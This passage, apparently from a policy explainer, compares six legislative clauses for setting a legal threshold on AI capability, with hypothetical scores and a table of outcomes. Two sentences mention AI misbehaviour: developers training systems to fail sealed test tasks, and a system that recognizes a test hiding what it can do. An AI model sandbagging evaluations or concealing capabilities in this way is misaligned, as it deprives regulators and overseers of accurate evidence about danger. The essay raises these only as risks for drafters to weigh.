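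The three cases use numbers from earlier examples, with unaided specialists scoring 100 in 2026. In the first, the 2030 system and specialists with 2029 tools both score 200, while unaided specialists still score 100. No evaluator has found a listed ability. In the second, a system scores 140 while unaided specialists fall from 100 to 80. With a popular AI tool, they still score about 120. In the third, a developer has a system that scores 290. A rival then releases one that scores 200, which raises the score of AI-assisted specialists from 147 to 210, as in the four-system example.

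| Clause | The 2030 system | Specialists lose skill | A rival releases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed date | illegal | legal throughout | illegal throughout |
| 2. Present-day unaided people | illegal | legal, then illegal | illegal throughout |
| 3. Present-day AI-assisted people | legal | legal throughout | illegal, then legal |
| 4. Stricter of two baselines | illegal | legal, then illegal | illegal throughout |
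| 5. Fixed date with review | illegal unless a vote has raised the line | legal unless a vote has lowered it | illegal unless a vote has raised it |
| 6. Dangerous ability | legal | legal unless an evaluator finds a listed ability | legal unless an evaluator finds a listed ability |

### The best defence of each clause

A fixed date gives developers a threshold they can look up. It also means that the regulator has to persuade specialists to work without AI only once, in a year when enough of them are still willing to. The drawback is that the sealed tasks must remain valid through many years of use.

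Supporters of the second clause can answer that annual tests need no archive. The regulator can write new tasks each year and give them to people and AI systems at the same time, so few answers have time to leak. The baseline would also change if people lost skill, unlike a fixed-date baseline. But the regulator would have to find willing specialists every year, and METR's experience suggests that this will get harder. Developers would also bear the risk that the baseline falls.

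The third clause is the easiest to administer because nobody has to give up AI. It also comes closest to how defenders and supervisors work, and it is unlikely to outlaw ordinary software. But its supporters have to accept the result in the last column of the table, where a rival's product launch legalizes a system that scores nearly three times as high as an unaided specialist.

One reason to combine two baselines is that each can serve if the other fails. If developers learn the 2026 tasks and train their systems to fail them, the annual tests still provide a line. If too few specialists turn up for the annual tests, the 2026 score remains. The line also rises again when human scores recover, up to 150, whereas a line that could only fall would stay at its lowest point. A single badly recruited panel could still lower the line enough to outlaw a system for a year. Drafters could reduce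 that risk by requiring two low results in a row before the line falls.

A scheduled review suits legislators who doubt that anyone can set the line correctly the first time. If researchers find a danger below the line, legislators receive a report within two years with a proposal to vote on. Companies would lobby at every review, and some would argue for a higher line to allow their next product, but they would at least have to do so in public.

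The last clause addresses the harm directly. It would catch a system that is mediocre at most tasks but can shut down a power grid, which the other five might miss because they average over many tasks. It also needs no human contestants, so refusals and lost skill don't affect it. But evaluators must rely on partial evidence, and a system that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. If they find no dangerous capability, a system that beats every unaided expert in every field stays legal. Legislators who won't accept that could join this clause to the fixed-date clause with "or", as Sanders and Casar join the two halves of their definition.
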